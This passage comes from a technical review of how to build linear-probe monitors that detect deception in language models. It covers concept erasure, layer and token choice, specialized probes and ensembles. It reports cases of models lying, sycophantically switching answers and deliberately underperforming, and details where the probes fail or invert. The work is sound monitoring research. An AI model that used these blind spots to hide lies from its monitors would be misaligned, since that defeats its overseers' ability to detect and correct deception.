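The results show that the label can be read from many directions, so an attacker or a shift in the data would have to disturb many of them to hide it completely. This doesn't establish that the model has 100 kinds of deception or that a monitor needs 100 detectors. Larger models have longer activation vectors, with more room for copies of the same information. Arguments for a wrong answer may also differ from arguments for a right one in many ways, such as how strained or specific they are, and each difference could supply directions. Boxo and colleagues themselves doubt that asking for incorrect arguments captures true deception.

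### Erasing the label in one step

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, explain why the difference of means works so well. They prove that, for every convex loss, including the one logistic regression minimizes, linear probes can do no better than a constant guess exactly when the classes have the same average activation. With such a loss, replacing every activation with its class average never raises a linear probe's average loss. If the class averages are equal, the replaced activations are all the same point, and the best the probe can do is guess according to how common each class is.

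Their method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. It first whitens the activations, which means rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction. It then projects out the direction that joins the class averages and undoes the whitening. For two classes, this comes down to

*h*′ = *h* − [*w* · (*h* − μ) / (*w* · δ)] δ

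where μ is the overall average, δ is the difference of means, and *w* = Σ⁻¹δ, with Σ the covariance of all the activations. LEACE therefore measures each activation along the discriminant direction but moves it along the difference of means.

In the two-dimensional example, *w* is (0.8, 0.6), δ is (3, 1) and *w* · δ is 3.0. If the classes are equally large, μ is (1.5, 0.5). The deceptive average is 1.5 above μ along *w*, so it moves by half of δ (1.5/3.0) and lands on μ. The honest average moves by half of δ in the opposite direction and also lands there.

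LEACE does much less damage than INLP. Belrose and colleagues tried to remove information about 18 part-of-speech categories from BERT, an older language model. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left the categories partly readable, while LEACE removed 17 dimensions.

LEACE can't count directions, however. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that with a yes-or-no label, LEACE removes at most one direction in the whitened space. The count would therefore be one no matter how many directions the model uses to represent deception. LEACE is more useful when the labels used for erasing differ from those used for testing. For example, a builder can erase whatever separates true from false statements about geography, then check whether a probe can still detect lies about insider trading. If it can, the lies have a signal separate from the one erased.

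Equal averages also don't remove every trace of the label. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that a linear score can still be informative by AUROC. Suppose five deceptive replies score 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and five honest ones all score 2. Both averages are 2, but the honest reply scores higher in 20 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.20, or 0.80 with the sign reversed. A nonlinear classifier can also detect what remains of the label. In an experiment by Ravfogel and colleagues, 35 rounds of INLP lowered a linear classifier's accuracy on gender from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85%.

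### Limiting the probe to k dimensions

The remaining test measures how many dimensions a probe needs. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. The researcher fits a probe to the activations' coordinates along the first *k* directions and checks how the AUROC rises with *k*.

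A permutation baseline shows how high a score luck alone could produce. The researcher shuffles the labels, repeats the whole procedure many times, and accepts a result only if it beats, say, 95% of the shuffled runs. With 20 deceptive and 20 honest test replies, shuffled labels produce an AUROC of 0.65 or more about one time in 20, so a score of 0.65 with the correct labels would barely pass.

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, ran this test on Google's Gemma 3 models, which have 1 to 27 billion parameters. A Papernotes summary of the paper gives these AUROCs for factual questions that the models answered under an instruction to be honest or to lie:

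| Components | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.609 | 0.661 | 0.804 | 0.672 |
| 3 | 0.816 | 0.963 | 0.845 | 0.819 |
| 5 | 0.908 | 0.981 | 0.938 | 0.990 |
| 10 | 0.977 | 0.994 | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| 50 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.999 |

One component reaches only 0.61 to 0.80, while five or more recover most of the signal. Kumar takes this as evidence that the signal does not lie in a single direction.

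The table alone doesn't support that conclusion. A linear probe on five components takes a weighted sum of them, which is the same as a dot product with a single direction in the original space. The full probe, which scored at least 0.998 on this data, also uses a single direction. The top row shows only that the direction of greatest variation is a poor detector.

The same thing happens in the earlier example of difference of means versus discriminant analysis. The first principal component points almost entirely along the noisier of the two numbers and has an AUROC of 0.65. A detector that uses both components has an AUROC of 0.93 and is still a single direction.

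Kumar's transfer results are better evidence. Probes trained on one kind of deception did badly on others, and the choice of layer did not explain the failure. So a direction that works for one dataset is often wrong for another, even if each dataset needs only one direction.

Surprisingly, the permutation test found no significant dimensions within any single kind of deception. Kumar suggests that the signal is spread over many features, each too weak to pass the test alone. This is quite possible. If 25 independent components each had an AUROC of 0.58, none would stand out in a test with 40 replies, but together they would reach 0.84. An ensemble of weak detectors would benefit from the same effect, but here an ordinary linear probe already combines the components.

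Training on more varied data improved these probes more than any change in geometry did. When the prompts asked for unusual styles, such as pirate talk or Shakespearean English, the 27B probe's average AUROC fell to 0.485, according to Papernotes. After Kumar added four styles to the training data, the average AUROC on four unseen styles was 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B model. The retrained probe was still linear, so a single direction that worked across styles already existed, but training on the narrower data had not found it.

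It is less clear that this direction detects deception. The probe could be detecting an instruction to lie, as with any paired-instruction data. Papernotes reports that 29% to 41% of the replies labelled deceptive may not have been lies, since the models sometimes gave the right answer anyway. Kumar ruled out one alternative, that the probes only measure how uncertain the model is about its next word. Removing the part of the signal that uncertainty could predict lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004.

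### A spectrum from general to specific

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model contains some directions that separate honest from false statements in every domain, some that do so in a few domains and some that do so in only one. A probe trained on one domain picks up a mixture of these directions, so its failure in other domains doesn't prove that no general direction exists.

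To test this, the team built FLEED, a collection that covers fictional, logical, empirical, ethical and definitional truth. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 1,200 statements for each type except the ethical one, half of them true, and the team removed ambiguous ones by hand. Typical examples are that Peter Pan can fly (fictional) and that humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes (empirical). For the ethical type, the team used 4,000 short descriptions of right and wrong actions from an existing dataset.

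The next dataset covers sycophantic lying. The team first asked the model a science or mathematics question neutrally to establish its belief, then asked again with a made-up biography of an expert user who preferred a particular answer. If the model dropped its own answer to agree with the user, the reply counted as a lie. The honest control used the same question and biography, but the user preferred the answer the model already believed. Llama 3.3 70B switched its answer to agree with the user 8.5% of the time.

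In another dataset, which the team calls expectation-inverted, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. True statements then count as lies because they violate the user's request. This label is close to a measure of disobedience, so a probe that tracks knowing falsehoods should fail on it. The team also used three existing test sets, on insider trading, deliberate underperformance and role-play.

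Logistic-regression probes at layer 33 of Llama 3.3 70B had AUROCs above 0.95 on the type of data they were trained on. Probes trained on one FLEED type also worked well on the others and on some existing test sets, but their AUROCs were only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying, where older probes also failed. The sycophancy result is more worrying because the model had given a different answer when it was not under pressure.

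The team then trained one probe on all the domains together. On each domain, including sycophantic lying, it did about as well as the best individual probe. So one direction can hold the signal for all these kinds of lie, as long as the training data includes them.

One direction can detect several kinds of lie even if the model has no general representation of lying. Suppose factual lies shift an activation only along its first number and sycophantic lies only along its second. The direction (1, 1, 0) detects both, though the two shifts have nothing in common. It would miss a third kind of lie that shifts only the third number. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general directions may be sums of specific ones.

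#### Why ordinary cosine similarity misleads

Researchers often compare probes by their cosine similarity and take a low value as evidence of separate directions. Ying and colleagues show why this is risky. They weight the comparison by Σ, the covariance of the test data:

cos_Σ(*w*_A, *w*_B) = *w*_Aᵀ Σ *w*_B / √[(*w*_Aᵀ Σ *w*_A)(*w*_Bᵀ Σ *w*_B)]

Two probes can have very different directions and still rank replies almost identically. Take the directions (1, 2) and (1, −2), whose ordinary cosine similarity is (1 − 4)/5 = −0.6. If the first number in the activations has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated, the weighted similarity is (100 − 4)/(100 + 4) = 0.92. It is high because the probes differ only in how they weight the second number, which varies far less than the first.

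Real activations are similarly lopsided. The team estimates that its data effectively uses fewer than 200 of the 8,192 dimensions in Llama 3.3 70B. Across pairs of datasets, weighted similarity explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe transferred (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for ordinary similarity. The low similarities between datasets in the hallucination study by Lee and colleagues may therefore partly reflect noise in the probes' weights.

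The figure of 0.98 is less surprising given that the weighted similarity is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe was trained on that kind of data and ranks it almost perfectly, any probe with closely correlated scores will also rank it well. The formula therefore requires a good probe for the target domain. We can use it to explain a failure afterwards, but not to predict how a monitor will do on a kind of deception nobody has collected examples of.

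The geometry also changes with training. Probes trained on FLEED without its ethical part had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B. In the versions tuned to be assistants, the figures were 0.62 and 0.59. The Qwen models showed a similar change only with a stronger regularization penalty. A builder should probably repeat these tests after each update to the monitored model.

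#### Separating the general from the specific

Ying and colleagues adapted INLP to look for both general and domain-specific directions. Their version, Stratified INLP, first trains a probe on all domains, projects out its direction and repeats. This gave five general directions. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on insider trading, and the next four also did well across domains.

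The team then projected out directions shared by smaller groups of domains and ran INLP separately on each domain. Most of the remaining directions had high accuracy on their own domain and were close to chance on the others. The paper's main text and appendix give different numbers for how many directions the team removed at the intermediate steps, so the exact counts are not very reliable. The finding that some directions work in only one domain is more solid.

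To look for directions between these extremes, the team used LEACE to erase the information that separates true from false in one FLEED type, then trained new probes on the altered activations. The new probes still worked perfectly on their own domains. They fell to chance on the erased type, as expected from the mathematics. They transferred to some of the other domains but failed on the rest, and which ones failed depended on which type the team had erased.

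In a mathematical model fitted to these results, most of the signal lies in groups of directions shared by three to six domains. This suggests that the signal is spread across several partly shared directions. But a probe trained after erasure can use only the signal that remains, so the erasure may account for some of this spread.

### Readable information may be a correlate, a copy or unused

All these tests measure what an outside classifier can read, which might be something that merely accompanies deception in the data. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe can rely on such a correlated feature even under ideal conditions. Even when the concept's own features separate the classes perfectly, a probe that seeks the widest gap between classes will put weight on a correlated feature if that feature helps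 to separate the few examples closest to the boundary. INLP then projects out a mixture of the concept and the correlated feature, and after enough rounds it can destroy all the information in the activations.

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) compared two fine-tuned copies of each of five models, one trained on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones. Probes separated the copies almost perfectly. But a control experiment showed that fine-tuning alone, whatever the content of the data, left a trace that probes could detect with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. The paper found that this trace was largely distinct from the signal for wrong answers. Even so, the direction for wrong answers performed near chance on paraphrased questions, which suggests that it depended heavily on wording.

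In the same study, the effective rank (roughly the number of directions along which activations vary appreciably) differed widely between model families, from close to 1 in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to between 60 and 260 in Gemma 2. Effective rank covers all the variation in the activations, not only the part related to honesty, so it is little help in deciding how many detectors a monitor needs.

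A probe may rely mainly on features that only correlate with deception. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* split activations into principal components and used a language model to rate whether each one reflected a kind of deception likely to appear elsewhere, based on the texts that scored highest and lowest on it. A probe restricted to the best-rated components closed 78% of the gap between an ordinary probe and one using the ideal choice of components on a test about insider trading, but only 25% on a test about deliberate underperformance. The components that ordinary probes weighted most heavily seemed to capture surface features of the training data.

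A probe may read a direction that the model doesn't use. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from BERT one layer at a time. Word predictions worsened most when they erased it at layer 11, although probes read it best in earlier layers. They also erased it from every layer of several newer models. In Llama 7B, prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions had no visible effect. An older and cruder erasure method raised the error to 3.24. Erasure can therefore exaggerate how much a model relies on a concept if it also damages other information.

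Steering can also test whether the model uses a direction. Ying and colleagues added the directions from Stratified INLP to layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B while it answered 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they compared the probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Most domain-specific directions helped, and on average they raised the log ratio of the correct answer's probability to the wrong answer's by 0.05, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07.

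These effects are tiny. A change of 0.05 raises the ratio by about 5%, and the interventions mostly strengthened answers the model already favoured. The test also suits the factual directions because all the questions were factual. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. The result fits the idea that the general direction is a sum of specific ones and is useful for reading the signal but not part of the mechanism, though the evidence is much too weak to establish this.

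Whether a direction helps produce the lie matters less for monitoring than for steering, because a monitor can use any signal that reliably accompanies lying. But a signal that plays no part in producing the lie could disappear after further training while the model continues to lie, and nothing in the model's behaviour would reveal the change.

### One direction, many, or a mixture

The evidence is against the simplest one-direction view, that a probe trained on any kind of deception finds a direction that works for all kinds. Kumar's probes and those of Ying and colleagues failed to transfer in important cases. Some probes did worse than guessing. A LessWrong post, *Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes*, took probes trained on role-play and tested them on deliberate underperformance in five models. Every AUROC was below 0.3, and reversing the sign of the probes' scores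 gave 0.73 to 0.84. If the two kinds of deception had nothing in common, the AUROCs would have been near 0.5. It seems more likely that the probes picked up something present in both datasets that was associated with deception in one and honesty in the other.

There is good support for a weaker version of the claim, that one direction may be enough for any set of known kinds of deception. The joint probe of Ying and colleagues and Kumar's probe trained on varied styles both support it. The direction's accuracy on those kinds doesn't depend on whether it represents a single concept or a sum of several.

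INLP counts give little support to the many-direction view, for the reasons the two-dimensional example illustrates. Fitting extra directions to the same data doesn't seem to help either. Moustafa and colleagues compared ordinary logistic regression with an INLP-based probe and with one that uses two dimensions, one for truth and one for whether a statement is negated. Across four kinds of lie and two layers of Mistral Small 3.1, the average AUROCs were 0.47, 0.47 and 0.48. A probe trained on half of each test set, reading the model's response to a follow-up question, averaged 0.93, so the signal was present but the three probes trained on other data missed it.

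Matching probes to particular kinds of deception gives better evidence that the signal lies in many directions. Natarajan and colleagues found that the best single probe improved AUROC by 0.032 over their baseline, while choosing the best probe for each kind of deception improved it by 0.108. The larger figure is an upper bound because they chose the probes after seeing the results. On synthetic data, where they knew the kind of deception in advance, the matched probes also often beat the baseline.

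Ying and colleagues' mixed view, that directions exist at every degree of generality, fits all these findings best, but partly because it is compatible with almost any pattern of successes and failures. A harder test would be to use it to predict which new kind of deception a general direction would catch, before anyone collected examples.

A builder can test whether separate detectors would help with the kinds of deception they already have examples of. They can train one probe on all the kinds and a separate probe on each, then compare the results on held-out examples of every kind. If the separate probe does better on one kind, that is a reason to give that kind its own detector. In the data of Ying and colleagues, the two approaches performed almost equally, so separate detectors would have added little, even though INLP could always find another direction.

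## How to choose a set of different detectors

An extra detector is useful if it catches lies that the existing ones miss, or clears honest replies that they flag. The detectors in a set should therefore make different errors. To achieve this, a builder can vary the layer or tokens that each detector reads, or the kind of deception it is trained on. A builder can also train a detector to classify something other than deception, such as whether the reply is terse.

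A detector can also differ from the others by being wrong. Suppose two detectors each have an AUROC of 0.76, with independent normal noise. Averaging their scores gives an AUROC of 0.84, and adding a third detector like them raises it to 0.89. But if the third detector is inverted, with an AUROC of 0.24, the average falls to 0.66, which is worse than either good detector alone.

### Different layers

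Some information becomes readable at earlier layers of a model than other information, so probes at several layers might cover more kinds of lie than a probe at one. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a logistic-regression probe at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Their main results are for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. The probes had to separate true from false statements of several types: simple facts ("The city of Paris is in France"), negated facts, counts of how many cities in a list belong to a country, and arithmetic.

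Probes for simple facts were almost perfect from layer 4. Probes for arithmetic improved at much later layers, and at layer 12 even sums with a single operation gave an AUROC of only about 0.65. A monitor reading only an early layer would probably miss a false calculation. Adding layers doesn't fix every failure, though. At layer 25, a probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82.

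The early layers have a worse problem. Between layers 4 and 10, the probe trained on simple facts had an AUROC close to 0 on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", meaning it ranked nearly every false statement as truer than the true ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe ranked them correctly.

A made-up example with two numbers per activation shows how this can happen. The second number indicates whether the statement is true. The first does the same for ordinary statements but has the opposite sign for negated ones. In the early layer, the first number is large and the second is small, while in the later layer the reverse is true. The probe's direction is a scaled-down version of the difference of means between true and false ordinary statements.

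| Statement | Early layer | Score along (4, 1) | Later layer | Score along (1, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, ordinary | (4, 1) | 17 | (1, 4) | 17 |
| False, ordinary | (−4, −1) | −17 | (−1, −4) | −17 |
| True, negated | (−4, 1) | −15 | (−1, 4) | 15 |
| False, negated | (4, −1) | 15 | (1, −4) | −15 |

Both probes are perfect on ordinary statements, so nothing in the training data distinguishes them. On negated statements, the early one is exactly wrong.

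Measurements on Llama 3.1 8B are consistent with this. Poulis and colleagues estimated how much of the truth-related variation in the activations each signal explained. At layer 7, the signal that flips with negation explained about 38% and the one that doesn't flip explained about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and by layer 16 the signal that doesn't flip explained more than the other.

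The usual ways of picking a layer give limited protection against probe failures. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) chose the layer where the variance between true and false statements was largest relative to the variance within each class. For Llama 3.1 8B this was layer 12, where the two signals are equally strong. At this layer, their probes beat chance on negated statements for four of six topics. They failed on all six for Llama 2 7B and succeeded on all six for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B. Bao and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable models represent truth more consistently. The results across layers suggest that some of the failures come from the choice of layer as well as from the model.

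Poulis and colleagues also found that probes for simple facts point in different directions in the early layers but become similar to one another in the late ones. Early-layer probes therefore offer the most variety, but inversion also occurs in those layers. Late-layer probes are safer but partly redundant.

#### A rule for dropping layers

Hollinsworth and colleagues train one probe per layer and keep it only if its training loss, averaged over the last five logged steps, is below 0.6, a cut-off they took from an earlier study. With equal numbers of honest and deceptive examples, a probe that always outputs 50% has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. At a loss of 0.6, a probe gives the correct label a probability of about 55% (as a geometric average), so the rule removes only layers where the probe has learned almost nothing. In their final probes, all six layers passed, and the highest loss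 was 0.51.

This rule does not use the test data, but it would not remove an inverted early layer, because a probe that separates its own training examples almost perfectly has a very low loss. To catch such a layer, the builder can also run each layer's probe on labelled examples in a different form, such as negated statements, and drop any probe with an AUROC below 0.5.

#### Why another study found that layers hardly matter

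Layer explained only 2.7% of the variation among Natarajan and colleagues' 2,000 probes, which were on layers 20, 25 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B. This is compatible with the inversions in Llama 3.1 8B, which occurred between 13% and 31% of the way through the model, because the three Gemma layers are between 48% and 74% of the way through its 42 layers. If inversions occur at the same relative depth in Gemma, they would be in roughly layers 5 to 13.

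A factor's share of the variance also depends on how widely a study varies it. Natarajan and colleagues wrote 57 pairs of instructions but tried only three layers. When they repeated the analysis on Llama 3.3 70B, the layer's share was still small, at 5.8%, compared with 71.0% for the wording. The choice among middle and later layers therefore seems to matter little for these probes.

### Different tokens

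Adding detectors that read different parts of the same reply seems to help little. Natarajan and colleagues compared probes that read the first five tokens, the first ten, all but the last five, all but the last ten, and only the tokens that belong to the chat format. This choice explained less than 1% of the variation in performance on both Gemma and Llama. Probes with similar average performance could still make different errors, but this result gives no reason to expect much from combining them.

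Labeling the tokens differently may help more. *Try training token-level probes*, a write-up of a short research sprint, describes a probe trained with a label for each token instead of one for the whole statement. It beat a probe trained on averaged activations, even at detecting whether a whole statement was false. In a quick test, however, it did not immediately generalize to unfamiliar data.

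A larger change is to ask the model a question after its reply and read the activations there. The Did-You-Lie probe of Cooney and colleagues reads the activations at the token where the model answers "yes" or "no" to a question such as "did you lie in the last message?" To train it, they asked models which country a famous city is in, with instructions to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. An honest model and one that denies its lie both answer "no", so the probe can't tell them apart by the answer alone. The hope is that asking about lying makes the lie easier to detect in the activations.

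Results on simpler statements give this some support. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, the resulting probe directions were almost at right angles to those from the bare statements. When they kept the question but left out "Answer:", the directions were again close to the originals, so the shift seems to depend on the model being about to answer. Reading at that point also helped some probes transfer. A probe trained on arithmetic with two operations transferred only weakly to simple, negated and combined facts when the statements stood alone, but averaged 0.96 with instructions of this kind.

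Probes of different designs can fail on different datasets. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective*, its account of the lie-detection competition, reports results on Google's Gemma 3 for two of the organizers' baselines, a mean probe and a Did-You-Lie probe. On one validation set, the mean probe had an AUROC of 0.812 and the Did-You-Lie probe 0.338. On the other, the mean probe had 0.464 and the Did-You-Lie probe 0.705.

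Someone building a set of detectors wants this kind of disagreement, but averaging these two probes would have mixed a good signal with a misleading one on both datasets, because each probe did worse than guessing where the other was useful. The Did-You-Lie recipe also uses its own training data, so the token position may not be the cause of the disagreement.

Varying the wording of the follow-up question may also make detectors differ, mainly on small models. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested three questions on agents that sometimes pursued a hidden task: whether the agent had acted against the user's intent, whether it had done anything the user had not asked for, and whether it had worked towards a hidden side task. They filled in "Yes." and "No." as answers and took the difference between the probe's two scores, which cancels anything in the conversation that raises both equally. Depending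 on the question, a single probe's AUROC varied by up to 0.33 on the smallest Qwen 3.5 model, which has 2 billion parameters, but by at most 0.06 on Qwen 3.5 models with 9 billion or more.

### Different kinds of deception

The variety of a set of detectors depends on the contrast each probe learns from. The published probes that von Klinski and colleagues compared differed mainly in their training data, and their results varied widely. Natarajan and colleagues found that the training dataset explained only 2.5% of the variation among their probes, but their datasets differed only in what the model recited, such as comparisons, chains of cause and effect, or negations. One dataset contained no facts, only the tokens of the chat format. The label came from the contrast between honest and deceptive instructions, which stayed the same across datasets.

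The wording of those instructions explained 70.6% of the variation, so the team used it to build specialized probes. They took 16 kinds of deception from a 1991 book on human performance and had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write an honest and a dishonest instruction for each. For evasion, for example, the honest instruction is to answer directly and concisely, and the dishonest one is to deflect or change the subject. Seven further pairs covered behaviour that isn't deceptive, such as joking and role-play. Another 34 pairs expressed the general contrast between honesty and dishonesty in different ways.

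The team trained a probe on each pair at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten deception datasets. The baseline was the instruction pair from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues.

| Choice of probe | Mean AUROC over ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Baseline instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on 150 held-out examples | 0.721 |
| Best specialized probe for each dataset, chosen with hindsight | 0.797 |

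The last figure is an upper bound that assumes perfect selection. It comes from running every specialized probe on each dataset and reporting the highest score. A monitor on live traffic can't select probes this way, because the type of deception isn't known in advance and there are no labels to show which probe did best.

Picking the top-scoring probe in this way also rewards luck. If 16 probes all had a true AUROC of 0.70 and made independent errors, the best score among them would average about 0.765 on a dataset of 200 replies, half of them deceptive. The real probes' errors overlap, which would make the effect smaller, but some of the datasets have fewer than 200 replies, which would make it larger.

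Natarajan and colleagues tested whether the best probe's advantage was luck by splitting each dataset in half, choosing the best probe on one half and ranking it on the other. It came first again in 45% of cases, compared with 6.25% expected by chance, and was in the top three in 67%. Much of the advantage is therefore real, though not equally in every case. The table shows some of the individual results.

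| Dataset | Baseline | Best specialized probe |
|---|---|---|
| Lies about known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Doubling down on such lies | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| A game of convincing the user | 0.984 | 0.985 |

The first three datasets account for more than half of the total gain, though even their best probes are weak detectors. The gain on the first dataset is the most convincing, because the same probe was best in nine of ten random splits. For doubling down, the ranking of the probes on one half of the data hardly predicted the ranking on the other (a rank correlation of 0.20), so that gain may not hold on new data.

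In the first row, specialization also repaired an inversion. The winning probe was trained on instructions about giving the convenient answer under pressure, and a probe trained on instructions for outright lies also did much better than the baseline. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson and truthfully answers a question about whether the company knew of software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The baseline flagged this answer as deceptive, but the outright-lie probe did not. The team suspects that the baseline treats the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie, much like the earlier probes that seemed to detect disobedience.

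#### When the kind of deception is known in advance

A fairer test of specialization is to choose the kind of deception first and then check whether the matching probe does well. Natarajan and colleagues built 16 synthetic datasets, one for each kind, by prompting a model either to show the behaviour or not to, with wording that differed from the training instructions. The matching probe beat the baseline on 12 of the 16 datasets and ranked in the top three of the 16 probes on 8, compared with about 3 expected by chance. The AUROCs for evasion, hoaxes and forgery were 0.999, 0.993 and 0.989.

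These results are encouraging, but detecting deception in real use is harder. In both the training and test data, the model deceived because it was instructed to, so a probe could score well by detecting the instruction. For evasion, hoaxes and forgery, many of the other probes also scored highly, which suggests that the kinds of deception share a signal.

The choice also depends on whether the builder has labelled examples of the kind of deception to be detected. The probes the team trained directly on part of each real dataset did far better than the specialized ones, so a builder who has such examples should train on them. Specialized instructions are for builders who can describe a threat but have no examples of it.

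#### How many of the sixteen are really different

The team correlated the probes' scores over all the test replies and grouped those that rose and fell together.

| Group | Probes | Average correlation within the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evasion, exaggeration, false alarm, forgery, trick, white lie | 0.85 |
| 2 | Bluff, concealment, impersonation, outright lie, partial truth, dishonesty under pressure | 0.53 |
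| 3 | Backstabbing, hoax, pretense | 0.59 |
| 4 | Counterfeit | – |
| 5 | The seven probes for behaviour that isn't deceptive | 0.47 to 0.84 |

The sixteen probes fall into about four groups, and their names are a poor guide to which probes belong together. The counterfeit instruction tells the model to make up fake sources or evidence, and the forgery instruction tells it to fabricate details or evidence. These sound similar, but the two probes are in different groups, and forgery is grouped with white lies. Anyone building a combined detector therefore has to measure how correlated the probes are, because correlated detectors add less to a combined score.

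Keeping only one probe seems reasonable for the first group, but it would be a mistake for the second, whose probes are best at detecting different kinds of deception. The probe for dishonesty under pressure was best on lies about known facts, while the probe for instructions about concealment was best on deliberate underperformance.

The correlations are also hard to interpret as a measure of shared errors, because they combine honest and deceptive replies. Two detectors with AUROCs of 0.92 and independent noise still have an overall correlation of 0.5, because both give lies higher scores. It is better to compute the correlation separately for the honest and the deceptive replies in each dataset, so that any remaining correlation comes from errors the detectors share.

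Natarajan and colleagues recommend that organizations decide which kinds of deception worry them most, train probes for those, and consider combining several. They did not test any combination, so it is unknown how much of the gap between 0.721 and 0.797 an ensemble would close. Averaging all 16 probes would dilute the right one with 15 others, some of which may be inverted on the data being checked. Their grouping and specialized probes also come from one model at one layer, so a builder would have to repeat the measurements on the model they monitor.

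### Side questions

The remaining option is to train some detectors on something other than lying. For example, a sensitive lie probe could be used alongside the narrow probes that EleutherAI proposed, such as ones for terse replies or factual errors (deliberate or not).

If a lie probe reacts to style as well as to lying, a second probe that measures only style, such as a detector of short replies, can correct it. Style varied a lot in the competition, where some of the fine-tuned models told terse lies and others told comic ones, such as "Somalia is a delicious pasta".

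Suppose a lie probe adds 1 to a reply's score if it is a lie and 2 if it is terse, and half of the honest replies and half of the deceptive ones are terse. Honest replies then score 0 or 2, and deceptive ones score 1 or 3. The deceptive reply scores higher in three of the four equally likely pairs of scores, so the probe's AUROC is 0.75. A perfect detector of terse replies is useless for detecting lies on its own, with an AUROC of 0.5. But subtracting 2 from the probe's score for every reply that detector flags leaves all honest replies at 0 and all deceptive ones at 1, which raises the AUROC to 1.

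Keeping only detectors with an AUROC above 0.5 would exclude this side detector, so lie detectors and side detectors need different selection criteria. A lie detector should rank lies above honest replies on unfamiliar data. A side detector should accurately measure a property that misleads the lie detectors.

The seven control probes of Natarajan and colleagues might be useful in a set of different detectors. Their baseline often flagged harmless fiction, and a probe for role-play could help recognize such cases. Nobody seems to have tried this, and it could cause the set to miss some lies, because a model can also lie while playing a role.

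A side question can also decide whether to use a lie probe. In the competition, EleutherAI consulted its activation probe only when the conversation involved tools and when a second model checking the reply's claims found nothing it could verify. This limits the errors an unreliable probe can cause in other conversations.

Side detectors can cause false alarms. If most of the short replies in the training data happen to be lies, a combination fitted to that data will treat brevity as evidence of lying and flag honest models that give short answers. To prevent this, the builder needs short honest replies and long deceptive ones in the data used to set the weights.

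## How to combine the scores, and when more detectors stop helping

A set of detectors gives several scores for each reply, but an operator needs one number to compare with a cut-off. The simplest way to get it is a weighted sum. But if the detectors are all linear probes on the same activations, the sum is just another single-direction probe.

### When an ensemble is really one direction

Take several linear probes that read the same layer and average the activations over the same tokens. Probe *i* has the direction *w*ᵢ and the constant *b*ᵢ, and the builder gives it the weight *a*ᵢ. For an averaged activation *h*, the combined score is

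Σ *a*ᵢ(*w*ᵢ · *h* + *b*ᵢ) = (Σ *a*ᵢ*w*ᵢ) · *h* + Σ *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ

A weighted sum of linear probe scores is the same as the score of one linear probe, with one direction and one constant. For example, suppose two probes have the directions (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0, 1, 0), with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. On the activation (2, 5, 1) they score 2 and 5, so the combined score is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.9. The single direction (0.42, 0.3, 0.56) also gives 0.84 + 1.5 + 0.56 = 2.9, and it matches the combined score on every other activation. This is still true if the scores are first put on a common scale, because subtracting one constant from each score and dividing by another only changes the single probe's direction and constant.

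The sixteen specialized probes of Natarajan and colleagues all read layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B over the same tokens, so any weighted average of them is one direction at that layer. The average could match their hindsight result, which used a different probe for each dataset, only if a single direction did that well on all ten datasets.

Such an ensemble can still be a good way to find a direction. A probe fitted directly to Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 weights to set, while a combination of sixteen already trained probes has only sixteen, which leaves much less room for fitting noise. This can help a lot when there are few examples, as it did for the three-direction method in the hallucination study by Lee and colleagues. However, the ensemble can only find directions that are mixtures of the sixteen it starts with.

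Combining detectors can do more than a single direction at one layer only if the detectors read other layers or tokens, or if the builder combines their scores nonlinearly. Adding the scores of six linear probes on six layers of Llama 3.3 70B is equivalent to using one direction across all 6 × 8,192 = 49,152 activation values, which is a linear wide probe with weights chosen one layer at a time.

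Taking the maximum is a simple nonlinear way to combine scores. If two probes at the same layer score a reply 3 and −2, the average is 0.5 and the maximum is 3. A cut-off of 2 on the maximum flags any reply that scores above 2 on either probe, which no cut-off along a single direction can reproduce.

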